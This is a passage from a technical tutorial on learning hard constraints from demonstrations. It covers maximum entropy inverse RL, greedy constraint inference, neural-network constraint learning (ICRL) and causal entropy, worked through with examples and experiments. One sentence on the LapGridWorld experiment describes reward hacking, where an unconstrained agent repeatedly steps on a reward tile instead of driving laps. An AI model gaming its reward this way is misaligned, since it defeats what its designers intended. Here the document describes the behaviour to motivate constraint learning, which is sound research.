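The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how closely the expert optimises. At β = 0 all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the one with the highest reward. Z(C), the partition function, is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a finite horizon this sum is always finite.

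"Maximum entropy" refers to how Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential. Many distributions over routes match the recorded averages, such as the average distance on main roads. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, because it adds no other preference. Two routes with the same reward then have the same probability, even if one branches off early and the other late. A model that assigns probabilities action by action does not guarantee this. If two of three equally good routes share their first turning, such a model can give those two 25% each and the third 50%.

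The model predicts real route choices fairly well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 trips. On average, the predicted route matched the driver's for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected time.

In the park, with β = 1 and nothing forbidden, exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−3) = 0.050 and exp(−4) = 0.018. They add up to 0.203, so the walker goes round the hedge with probability 0.018/0.203, or 0.09. Forbidding a route removes its term from the sum and makes the others more likely:

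| Forbidden | Lawn | Pond | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| pond | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| lawn | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| lawn and pond | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If crossing the lawn instead carried a penalty worth an extra 5 minutes of reward, the walker would still do it 1.3% of the time. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) argues for learning hard constraints because rewards can discourage a behaviour but cannot specify that it must not occur.

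### The best constraint removes the most probability

Suppose there are N independent demonstrations and C permits them all. Their joint probability is the product of their exponentials, divided by Z(C) to the power N. The product depends only on the recordings and the known reward, so C affects the joint probability only through Z(C). The constraint set that makes the demonstrations most probable is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C) among those that permit every demonstration. If all candidate sets are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule this is also the most probable set given the demonstrations.

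Let m(C) be the probability, in the nominal model, of a trajectory that uses at least one pair in C. Forbidding C removes exactly these trajectories from the sum, so

Z(C) = Z(∅) (1 − m(C)),

where ∅ is the empty set. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, write the result in this form. Making Z(C) small is the same as making m(C) large, and this gives Scobee and Sastry's main result: choose the constraint that removes the most probability from the nominal model without ruling out any demonstration.

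In the park, the lawn accounts for 0.67 of the nominal probability and the pond for 0.24. If we may forbid only one of them, we should forbid the lawn. That multiplies the probability of each hedge walk by 1/(1 − 0.67), or about 3. Stocking and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn this evidence into a measure of confidence. If we start with even odds between "the lawn is forbidden" and "nothing is forbidden", one hedge walk raises the probability that the lawn is forbidden to 75%, and five raise it to 99.6%.

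The strength of this evidence depends on β, which Scobee and Sastry treat as part of the known reward. At β = 5, the nominal model gives the hedge walk a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A single detour then looks like overwhelming evidence of a constraint, although the walker may only be optimising less closely than we assumed.

### Why not forbid everything unseen?

In the last row of the table, forbidding both the lawn and the pond gives the recording a probability of 1, the highest possible. This is the earlier problem of forbidding too much. If any set of state-action pairs can be a candidate, forbidding every unseen pair always scores best.

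A single walk round the hedge is weak evidence that the pond is forbidden, because the walker would still take that route 27% of the time if only the lawn were forbidden. More demonstrations help because at least one would probably pass the pond if it were permitted. The chance that none does is 7% for two walks and 2% for three. A single walk past the pond shows that the pond is permitted, since any constraint that forbids it gives that walk a probability of zero. If ten walks all go round the hedge, their joint probability with only the lawn forbidden is about 2 in a million, so it is reasonable to forbid the pond as well.

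More data will not protect a route that is too poor for anyone to take, like the courier's ferry, so Scobee and Sastry also need a way to favour small constraints. One option is to restrict the candidates to a library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise size. Liu and colleagues write this as maximising the logarithm of m(C) minus a fixed penalty for each forbidden pair. If we count each route in the park as one unit, forbidding the lawn scores −0.41 before the penalty and forbidding both routes scores −0.09. Any penalty above 0.31 then keeps the pond open. (This formula can never conclude that nothing is forbidden, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

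Finding the best set under such a penalty may mean comparing all combinations, and 91 candidate constraints have about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Scobee and Sastry instead add one small constraint at a time and stop when the next one explains too little.

### Counting each trajectory once

Each small constraint forbids one state, one action wherever the agent takes it, or one feature, which is a property of a state-action pair such as being on grass. To compare these constraints, we need m(C) for each. Listing every trajectory is impractical even on a small grid, since eight possible moves over ten steps give about a billion sequences.

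The calculation starts with a backward pass, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced. With deterministic transitions and C already in force, it is

Zₜ(s) = Σₐ exp(β r(s, a)) Zₜ₊₁(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, the sum covers the permitted actions, and Z is 1 after the last step. (This is for γ = 1, with every trajectory lasting T steps.) It resembles backward induction, but adds up all the actions instead of keeping the best. The policy then picks each action with a probability equal to its share of the sum. This probability can differ from step to step, as we would expect with a fixed horizon.

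A forward pass then follows this policy from the starting state. Ziebart and colleagues used it to count the expected number of visits to each state. That is the wrong number here, because a trajectory that visits a forbidden state three times is still only one trajectory to remove. Scobee and Sastry therefore track two probabilities for each state and step:

- qₜ(s), the probability of being in state s at step t
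- fₜ(s), the probability of being there after having already touched the candidate constraint

If the agent takes an action that touches the candidate, all of the probability qₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) moves into the next state's "touched" total. If it takes any other action, only fₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) does. After T steps, the sum of f over all states is m(C). A single pass can compute m(C) for every candidate.

The courier who tosses a coin before each crossing takes the short bridge once on average, but m for that bridge is 3/4.

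### Adding one constraint at a time

The greedy algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the policy and m for every candidate, with the constraints chosen so far in force.
2. Discard the candidates that any demonstration touches.
3. Pick the remaining candidate with the largest m.
4. Add it to the constraint set, unless the improvement is too small, in which case stop.

Choosing the best combination of i constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a few sets to cover as much as possible. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But the greedy choice has a guarantee. After i rounds, it has removed at least

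1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best combination of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 1 for one constraint, 0.75 for two and about 0.70 for three, and it never falls below 0.63.

The greedy choice can fall short of the best one. Suppose four unrecorded routes through a larger park have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. A fountain stands on both of the likelier routes. The east gate is on one of these and one of the less likely routes, and the west gate is on the other two. The algorithm first forbids the fountain, which removes 0.5, and then one gate, which brings the total to 0.7. Forbidding the two gates instead would have removed 0.9, so the greedy result is 78% of the best, which is within the guarantee. In the next round the algorithm adds the other gate and reaches 0.9, but the fountain stays forbidden even though the gates alone would account for all four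 routes. The guarantee covers only the amount of probability removed, so the algorithm can meet it while forbidding the wrong places.

The size of the candidates also matters. Stocking and colleagues note that a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's odd behaviour, and advise using regions of equal size. Scobee and Sastry's candidates differ in size. Forbidding an action rules it out in every state, so it will often remove more probability than forbidding one state.

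### When to stop

The probability of the demonstrations would be a poor guide to when to stop, because it shrinks with every recording added, even if the model fits just as well. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from observed frequencies. If P_D(τ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory τ and P_C(τ) is the model's prediction under C, the divergence is

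KL(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(τ) ln( P_D(τ) / P_C(τ) ),

where the sum runs over the recorded trajectories. It is 0 if the two agree exactly. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold.

If the next constraint removes trajectories with total probability m under the current model, the predicted probability of every demonstration rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m). The divergence then falls by −ln(1 − m), whatever the demonstrations are. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 for this decrease, so a new constraint must remove trajectories with a total probability of more than 9.5% under the current model.

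If the first park also had a 9-minute route round its outer wall, the model would give the walker only a 0.7% chance of taking it once the lawn and the pond were forbidden. Forbidding the wall route too would gain almost nothing, so the algorithm would leave it open, which is how the method tends to keep constraints small.

However, the threshold does not stop the algorithm from forbidding the pond. With one hedge walk, forbidding the lawn reduces the divergence by 1.09, and then forbidding the pond reduces it by another 1.31. Both reductions are far above 0.1, so the algorithm forbids the lawn and the pond. It would do the same after a thousand hedge walks, because the KL divergence depends on the proportions of the recorded walks and not on their number. The number matters only because more recordings are more likely to include the pond.

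Suppose the algorithm has found all the real constraints, the demonstrators follow the model, and forbidding a permitted cell would remove probability m, just enough to meet the threshold h. The chance that all N demonstrations miss the cell is then (1 − m)ᴺ = exp(−hN).

| Demonstrations | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 90% |
| 16 | 20% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 37% |

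Likelier cells are safer than this. But a threshold ten times lower needs about ten times as many demonstrations for the same protection.

### The 9-by-9 grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right one, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Its reward is minus the distance it travels. Some cells have a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true environment had constraints on states, actions and features that the nominal model lacked.

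With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected feature constraints, then action constraints, then state constraints, and its selections matched true constraints. It missed at least one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move, so no constraint is needed to explain its absence from the demonstrations. The omission does no harm on this task, but if someone reused the learned constraints with a goal in the top-left corner, the agent would use the forbidden move freely.

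They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten fresh sets of demonstrations for each setting. The false positive rate, the share of selected constraints that were not real, went up as the threshold fell and down as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence could be very small while the false positive rate was high, because the algorithm fitted the few demonstrations closely by forbidding places the agent hadn't visited yet. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false positives once there were enough demonstrations.

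Scobee and Sastry drew the demonstrations from the same maximum entropy model that the algorithm assumes, so this was a favourable test. It shows that the method can recover constraints when its assumptions hold, but people may not walk the way the model predicts.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

In the second experiment, sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into 1-foot by 1-foot cells and turned each path into a sequence of cells. They recorded people walking through the empty space and used Ziebart and colleagues' method to learn a reward based on distance, rather than writing one by hand. The constraints therefore describe what changed when the obstacle appeared. They limited the algorithm to constraints on states.

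The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but did not select all of its cells. The cells it did select made the others unlikely to be visited, so adding them would have improved the predictions too little to pass the threshold. Chou and colleagues' method can also miss the inside of an obstacle, but because it can't prove that the inside is forbidden.

The algorithm also selected three cells that were not part of the obstacle. Scobee and Sastry note that a lower threshold could have captured the rest of the obstacle, but might also have added more such errors. According to the table above, a permitted cell at the threshold has a 20% chance of going untouched in 16 independent walks, so a few errors across a whole floor are unsurprising. The volunteers may also have kept further from the obstacle, or taken more similar paths, than the model predicts. In either case, the algorithm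 can account for an avoided cell only by forbidding it.

These errors are fairly harmless for a robot that has to cross the same floor. Three extra forbidden cells may lengthen its path a little. The missing obstacle cells are more dangerous, because the best path for a robot with a different start or goal may run through them.

### What the method has to know

Scobee and Sastry's derivation is exact only for deterministic transitions. When actions have random outcomes, a trajectory's probability depends on chance as well as reward, and their formula holds only approximately, and only if the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the greedy procedure to random transitions with computation of the same order. The method also needs a finite list of states and actions, so Stocking and colleagues divide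 a pendulum's continuous motion into cells before applying it.

The transitions must also be known, because the algorithm has to work out where the untaken routes lead. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also use better routes not taken, but without this requirement. They learn the dynamics near the demonstrations from the demonstrations, then use the learned model to generate routes that would have earned more reward. They treat these routes as examples of forbidden behaviour, so no robot has to break the constraint to produce them. In simulated robot tasks, the constraints they learned were more accurate and led to safer behaviour than those from existing methods that learn from fixed data sets. Their main method still requires the reward to be known.

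A wrong reward is hard to detect from the demonstrations. Suppose the walker likes the view from the hedge so much that her real reward for that route is −1 instead of −4. She would then choose it 67% of the time even if nothing were forbidden. A learner that counts only minutes would wrongly infer from these walks that the lawn is forbidden. The volunteers' experiment reduces this risk by learning the reward from the same kind of walk without the obstacle, but this requires recordings made before the constraint existed.

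Finally, every demonstration must respect the constraint. If 99 walkers avoid the lawn and one steps on it, any constraint set that forbids the lawn gives the whole collection a probability of zero, so the algorithm can never select that set. Scobee and Sastry suggest that later work relax this rule, since people often record behaviour without marking which attempts succeeded. Safe recordings have an advantage over the approach in an earlier chapter of Scobee's dissertation, which relies on people's judgements of how safe a robot's behaviour seems. Those judgements give information about a limit only when someone already thinks the robot is behaving unsafely.

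## A lap track and simulated robots: learning the constraint with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm compares candidate constraints one by one, which is practical for a grid of 81 cells. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list its states, and usually nobody can write down its transition probabilities. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden pairs with a function that a neural network learns from samples. Their method needs a simulator in which a learner can practise, but it doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities.

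The feasibility function ζ(s, a) takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted and 0 means forbidden. The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps:

ζ(τ) = ζ(s₁, a₁) × ζ(s₂, a₂) × … × ζ(s_T, a_T).

If every value were 0 or 1, the product would be 0 for any trajectory with a forbidden pair and 1 for all others, just as with a constraint set. Values in between allow gradual learning, because an algorithm can lower ζ from 0.6 to 0.5, whereas a pair is either in a set or not. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, which determine ζ.

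### The expert's average minus the learner's

With ζ in place of the yes-or-no test, the maximum entropy model gives each trajectory the probability exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) over all trajectories. (With continuous states the sum is an integral.) The average log-probability of N demonstrations is then

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ β r(τᵢ) + ln ζ(τᵢ) ] − ln Z.

To increase L, we need its gradient ∇L, which tells us how to change each parameter. The reward does not depend on θ, so it drops out. For the last term, the identity ∇ζ = ζ ∇ln ζ gives

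∇ln Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(β r(τ)) ∇ζ(τ) = Σ [ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z ] ∇ln ζ(τ).

The expression in square brackets is the probability of τ under the current model. The sum is therefore an average over the trajectories of a learner who behaves as the model predicts, and

∇L = (expert's average of ∇ln ζ(τ)) − (learner's average of ∇ln ζ(τ)).

Nobody has to calculate Z or list the trajectories, since samples are enough to estimate both averages.

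Take the park again, with β = 1, and suppose that each route has its own feasibility, starting at ½. Equal feasibilities leave the nominal probabilities unchanged. If the expert always goes round the hedge, the gradient looks like this:

| Route | Expert's share | Learner's share | Push on ln ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Pond | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Hedge | 1 | 0.09 | +0.91 |

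The feasibility of the lawn falls fastest, which matches the greedy algorithm's first choice. As the learner uses the lawn less, it takes the pond route more often, so the updates push the pond's feasibility down more strongly. The updates stop when the two averages agree.

### A preference for few constraints

In the park, the averages match only once the learner avoids the pond as well, so the learned constraint again forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. A neural network makes this problem worse because it can fit a few demonstrations very closely. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|, summed over the expert's and the learner's trajectories, which favours values of ζ close to 1. They set δ to 0.5 or 0.6.

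A short calculation shows how far this helps. Suppose we average the regulariser over each set of trajectories, and the expert takes a route with frequency e and the learner with frequency q. When ζ is close to 1, the total push on it is

(e − q) + δ (e + q).

With δ = 0.5, the push is upwards as long as the expert takes the route more than a third as often as the learner, so the regulariser allows a moderate mismatch. But if the expert never takes the route, e is 0 and the push is −q(1 − δ), which is downwards for any δ below 1. The regulariser can slow the pond's closing but can't prevent it, whereas a large enough fixed penalty for each forbidden pair would have kept it open.

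A route that neither of them takes, like the courier's ferry, has no samples, so its feasibility under the learned constraint depends on how the network generalizes from similar states and actions.

### Training the learner

The learner's trajectories have to come from a policy that suits the current ζ. Anwar and colleagues treat 1 − ζ as a cost and look for the policy that maximises

J(π) + H(π)/β − λ (E[1 − ζ(τ)] − α),

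where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. They improve the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Meanwhile the multiplier λ rises when the expected cost is above the budget α and falls when it is below. The entropy term is there because, without a constraint, the policy that maximises J(π) + H(π)/β is exactly the maximum entropy distribution.

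This is the slow part of the method, so Anwar and colleagues use each policy for several updates of ζ. The trajectories then come from a slightly outdated learner, and they correct for this with importance weights, which scale each old sample's count by how much its probability has changed. Suppose that out of 100 walks, 67 crossed the lawn, 24 passed the pond and 9 went round the hedge, and that an update halves the lawn's feasibility to ¼. Each lawn walk gets a weight of ½. The weighted counts are 33.5, 24 and 9, or 50%, 36% and 14%, which are the shares the new model predicts.

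Getting those percentages requires dividing by the average weight, here 0.665. Anwar and colleagues skip this division because they assume the average is close to 1. They also simplify the weights for long trajectories. The correct weight for a trajectory is the product of the ratios ζ_new/ζ_old over all its steps, and even a ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of about 0.00004. They instead weight each step by its own ratio, which avoids such tiny numbers but ignores how changes elsewhere in the trajectory affect its probability.

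Both shortcuts are reasonable only while ζ has changed little. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate the KL divergence between the old and new policies in both directions and stop updating ζ when either estimate passes a limit.

One of their two formulas is wrong as printed. It gives 2 ln ω̄, where ω̄ is the average trajectory weight, as an upper bound on the divergence of the new policy from the old. In the park this is 2 ln 0.665 = −0.82, but a KL divergence cannot be negative, and the true value is 0.06. The appendix derives the bound with the ratio inverted. Under the printed formula, an update that lowers ζ everywhere could never trigger this limit, however large the change. The bound for the other direction is sound and gives 0.12, compared with a true value of 0.06.

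The complete algorithm is:

1. Start with a random feasibility network and a random policy network.
2. Train the policy to collect reward under the current cost 1 − ζ, adjusting λ along the way.
3. Sample trajectories from this policy and compute their importance weights.
4. Update ζ with the expert's average minus the learner's weighted average, plus the regulariser.
5. Estimate the two KL divergences. If both are within their limits, repeat steps 3 and 4, up to ten times in the published experiments.
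6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### Where practice departs from the theory

The theory covers hard constraints, where the budget is zero. But the network's last operation is a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which approaches 1 without reaching it. Every trajectory therefore has some cost, and no policy can meet a budget of zero. The cost can be large even when each step looks safe. If ζ is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the trajectory's feasibility is 0.37 and its cost is 0.63.

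Anwar and colleagues say they set α to a very small positive value for this reason, but their table of settings lists a budget of 0.0 for every experiment. With that budget, λ can only rise, though it rises slowly if ζ gets close to 1 along the learner's route. The table also lists an entropy bonus 1/β of 0.0, which corresponds to an expert who optimises perfectly. The learner in the experiments therefore had no explicit incentive to spread its choices as the model assumes.

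Another difficulty is that a CMDP adds up costs step by step, while the feasibility of a trajectory is a product. The cost 1 − ζ(τ) does not split into one term per step. Taking logarithms solves this:

−ln ζ(τ) = Σₜ −ln ζ(sₜ, aₜ).

Liu and colleagues define the cost of a trajectory this way in their survey. Using 1 − ζ as the cost of each step gives nearly the same total when every ζ is close to 1. At ζ = 0.99, 1 − ζ is 0.0100 and −log ζ is 0.0101. For a pair that is almost certainly forbidden, with ζ = 0.001, 1 − ζ is 0.999 and −log ζ is 6.9. Because 1 − ζ can never exceed 1, λ has to become large before the penalty rules out a high-reward shortcut.

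Since exp(β r) ζ equals exp(β (r + (1/β) ln ζ)), the learner in the gradient formula loses exactly 1/β of reward for each unit of −ln ζ. The algorithm instead adjusts λ to meet a budget, so its samples come from a somewhat different learner than the one the formula describes.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also object to the product itself. They consider it too strict because a single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory count as unsafe, with no credit to the agent for returning to safe states. They also point out that a high reward can keep a trajectory attractive despite a doubtful step. At β = 1, a single step with ζ = 0.5 halves the probability of a trajectory, and 0.7 units of extra reward make up for that. Their method judges each step separately, using a value that combines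 expected reward and safety, and it had lower costs than ICRL in all four of their simulated tasks.

### The track, the cheetah and the ant

Anwar and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated environments. In LapGridWorld, an agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise round a track and earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. Its designers want it to drive clockwise laps. An agent without constraints earns more than the expert by stepping back and forth onto the same dollar tile. This is an example of reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way nobody intended. Forbidding tiles would not help because the expert drives over all of them, so ζ has to reject anticlockwise moves.

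HalfCheetah is a simulated robot with two legs, and Ant is one with four. Both earn reward for the distance they cover, and both move backwards more easily than forwards. The constraint forbids states where the robot's x-coordinate is below −3, so it acts like a wall behind the robot.

| Environment | State and action dimensions | Demonstrations | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapGridWorld | one tile number, two possible actions | 1 of 200 steps | 5 |
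| HalfCheetah | 18 and 6 | 10 of 1,000 steps | 10 |
| Ant | 113 and 8 | 45 of 500 steps | 10 |

The training runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine every random choice. The feasibility networks were small, with one layer of 20 units for the track and the cheetah and two layers of 40 for the ant. Anwar and colleagues measured violations per step and the reward in a version of the environment that ends the episode at the first violation, so an agent that ignores the constraint earns little.

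They compared ICRL with two baselines:

- The binary classifier trains ζ to tell the expert's trajectories from the learner's, using the standard loss for classification (cross-entropy). It trains the policy in the same way as ICRL.
- The adversarial baseline, GAIL-Constraint, adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains one network to distinguish the expert from the learner, and rewards the learner for behaviour that this network attributes to the expert. Here the learner maximises the known reward plus ln ζ.

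ICRL and the adversarial baseline both reached the expert's level of performance, and the binary classifier did much worse.

The classifier's poor result turned out to be weak evidence about the constraint it had learned. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, reran the original HalfCheetah code and compared the learned constraints directly. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the size of the region forbidden by both the true and learned constraints, divided by the size of the region forbidden by either. The two methods' constraints were equally accurate.

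The difference came from the policy step. Where the expert and the learner visit a state equally often, the classifier settles at ζ = ½, so the learner still incurs a cost in safe states. With a budget of zero, λ then grows without bound and the reward hardly affects the policy. ICRL's cost in such states goes to zero, and its λ levelled off. When Peng and Billard counted only states with ζ below 0.2 as forbidden, the classifier's λ levelled off too, and its reward eventually reached ICRL's.

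### Moving a constraint to another body

People learn a constraint instead of copying the expert so that they can use it elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues applied the constraint learned from Ant to two new agents, with five training runs for each. One was an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. The other was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for moving anticlockwise in a circle of radius 10 around the origin. Much of that circle lies beyond the wall at x = −3, so Point has to earn its reward on the permitted part.

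Most of Ant's 113 state variables don't apply to Point, so for this test Anwar and colleagues trained the feasibility network again on only Ant's x and y coordinates. This required knowing in advance which variables the constraint could depend on, and limiting the network to those variables already rules out many wrong constraints.

Only the agents with ICRL's constraint reached expert-level performance. With the two baselines' constraints, the new agents never broke the true constraint, but they earned even less reward than an agent that ignored it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines had forbidden too much. The original Ant task had not revealed this for the adversarial baseline, because bans on states away from the expert's route don't affect an agent that follows it. Point and the disabled Ant move differently and needed some of the states that the baseline had ruled out.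 Good performance on the training task is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right constraint.

However, the wall is an easy constraint to learn because it is a single straight boundary that depends on one coordinate. The experiments don't show whether ICRL could transfer an irregular boundary.

Anwar and colleagues also tested the method in HalfCheetah without the importance weights, without early stopping and without either, with five runs each, and varied the number of ζ updates per policy. They found that the method needs both the importance weights and early stopping to work well. Early stopping evidently helped despite the faulty formula, perhaps because of the limit in the other direction.

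### When the learner catches up with the expert

When training goes well, the learner increasingly visits the same states as the expert. At each of these states, the expert's samples push ζ up and the learner's push it down. The exact averages would cancel, but with a limited number of samples the difference between them is largely noise. Peng and Billard found in experiments that this noise can undo earlier learning. Once the learner avoids a forbidden region, it no longer produces samples that push ζ down there. They call this constraint forgetting. The greedy algorithm on a grid does not have this problem, because it never removes a constraint from its set.

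In a task where a robot has to go around an obstacle, ICRL had found most of the forbidden region by round 18. By round 26, the learner's paths were close to the demonstrations, and the network no longer marked part of that region as forbidden. By round 30, the learner was crossing the true boundary.

Their remedy comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which handles data in which only some of the positive examples are labelled. The expert's states are the labelled positives, since they are known to be permitted. The learner's states are unlabelled because a trajectory with a higher reward than the expert's probably breaks the constraint somewhere, but most of its states may be permitted.

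Suppose we train a classifier to separate the expert's data from the learner's, and let f be the expert's share of the data from permitted states. The classifier should return f in a permitted state and 0 in a forbidden one, because only the learner visits forbidden states. The threshold between them should therefore be f/2 instead of ½. If the expert and the learner visit permitted states equally often, f is ½, and a state counts as forbidden only when the classifier returns less than ¼.

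This works if f is the same in every permitted state, which is a strong assumption. If the pond is permitted but the learner goes there nine times as often as the expert, the classifier returns 0.1 and the method classifies the pond as forbidden. In practice, Peng and Billard set the threshold by hand, at 0.2 or 0.3.

They also changed the method to discard learner trajectories that earn less than the demonstrations, since these are probably bad attempts. It now stores the states that most clearly look forbidden in each round and reuses them in later rounds, which prevents forgetting. In five runs per task, the method learned more accurate constraints and had fewer violations than ICRL on the obstacle task and on one where a robot must stay between two straight walls. For an ant with the wall at x = −3, the difference was small.

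Later in 2024, in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), the same two researchers removed the assumption about f. Their new method first finds the learner's states that lie further than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state, and treats them as reliably forbidden. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these and the demonstrated states. The learner's other states have almost no effect on training, so the expert's and learner's data no longer push the classification of the same state in opposite directions.

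In one test, the methods had to infer a robot arm's speed limit from 30 demonstrations. Averaged over eight runs, the IoU was 0.87 for the new method and 0.77 for ICRL. The arm broke the limit in 3.5% of steps with the new method and 28.1% with ICRL. On HalfCheetah with the wall, the new method learned the most accurate constraint of the four methods tested but had the second-lowest rate of violations.

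The violation rates are low partly because the learned constraint forbids more space than it needs to. In a task where the arm has to avoid tall cylinders, the constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden space, and the arm entered that space in fewer than 1% of steps. But more than half of what the constraint forbade was in fact permitted. This need not matter if there is room to spare. In another test, a constraint learned around four cups still kept the arm clear of them when Peng and Billard moved the starting points and goals. In a tighter space, a constraint this broad could block the only route.

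The method's caution depends on the distance that the user chooses. At a distance of almost zero, the method forbids nearly everything the expert didn't visit. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the choice can be tricky, and a user who doesn't know the true constraint has little to base it on. If the walkers never pass the pond, its distance from the hedge determines whether the method forbids it.

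Both of Peng and Billard's methods still need a learner that tries forbidden behaviour, because they compare its mistakes with the expert's behaviour. This is harmless in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues count it among the main weaknesses of ICRL for real machines, along with the amount of practice ICRL needs and the lack of guarantees that the learned constraint is close to the true one. They note that even methods that learn from fixed data sets have often relied on recordings of behaviour that may have been unsafe.

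## Random outcomes and budgets above zero

The maximum entropy formula gives each whole trajectory a probability that grows with its reward. This makes sense when transitions are deterministic, because the agent's actions then fix its trajectory. When transitions are random, the trajectory also depends on chance, but the formula still models the agent as if it could choose the random outcomes.

Suppose a commuter can walk to the station in 4 minutes or go to the bus stop. With probability 0.1 a bus is waiting and she arrives in 1 minute. Otherwise the bus trip takes 10 minutes. Her reward is minus the number of minutes, and β = 1. The formula gives the three possible trips weights of exp(−1) = 0.37, exp(−4) = 0.018 and exp(−10) = 0.00005, so the 1-minute bus trip gets a probability of 95%, although a bus is waiting on only one day in ten.

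Multiplying each term by the probability of its random outcome helps only partly. With this change, the commuter goes to the bus stop on two days out of three and finds a bus there almost every time.

| Model | Bus waiting | Bus away | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as it stands | 95% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Each term multiplied by its odds | 67% | 0.07% | 33% |
| Causal entropy (explained below) | 0.06% | 0.5% | 99.4% |

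A commuter who knows the odds expects the bus to take 9.1 minutes and nearly always walks.

The error can produce false constraints. If the recordings show her walking every day, the model in the middle row puts 67% of its probability on trips she never makes. Forbidding the bus would reduce the KL divergence by 1.1, far above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so their greedy algorithm would add that constraint even though she avoids the bus only because it is slow.

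### Runs that nobody records

In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry address one part of the problem, which is how to handle actions that may lead by chance to a state with no permitted actions. They forbid any action that leads to such a state when transitions are deterministic, but when transitions are random, the same action may or may not lead there.

They assume that people hand over only recordings that respect the constraints, so the unlucky runs are missing from the data. They then adjust the model to match the runs that remain. If action a in state s leads to a dead end with probability e(s, a), the probability of every other outcome becomes

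p(s′|s, a) / (1 − e(s, a)),

and the share of action a in the recordings becomes proportional to π(a|s) (1 − e(s, a)).

On an icy day, a walker can take the river bank, which takes 1 minute and has a 0.1 chance of sliding her into the water, or the path behind the trees, which takes 2 minutes. If she ignores the water and β = 1, she takes the bank 73% of the time and the path 27%. If runs that end in the water are excluded, 71% of the remaining recordings are of the bank and 29% are of the path.

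Scobee and Sastry stress that the adjusted numbers describe the selected recordings and that the ice itself is as slippery as before. The adjustment cannot explain a walker who keeps off the bank because she fears the water, since nobody ever falls in under the adjusted model. It also doesn't solve the problem of chosen luck, for which they suggested using causal entropy.

### Counting only the agent's own randomness

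Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show where ordinary entropy goes wrong. With γ = 1, the entropy of a trajectory splits into two sums:

Σₜ H(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ),

where H(x | y) measures how uncertain x is when y is known. The sum on the left is the randomness of the environment. The sum on the right is the randomness of the agent's own choices, and this is the causal entropy.

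A model that maximises total entropy favours actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain. At β = 1, an action whose outcome depends on a fair coin gets a bonus equivalent to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of extra reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that this biases the model towards risky actions. Causal entropy removes the bonus because each of its terms depends only on the information available when the agent acts. If transitions are deterministic, the sum on the left is zero and the two kinds of entropy are equal.

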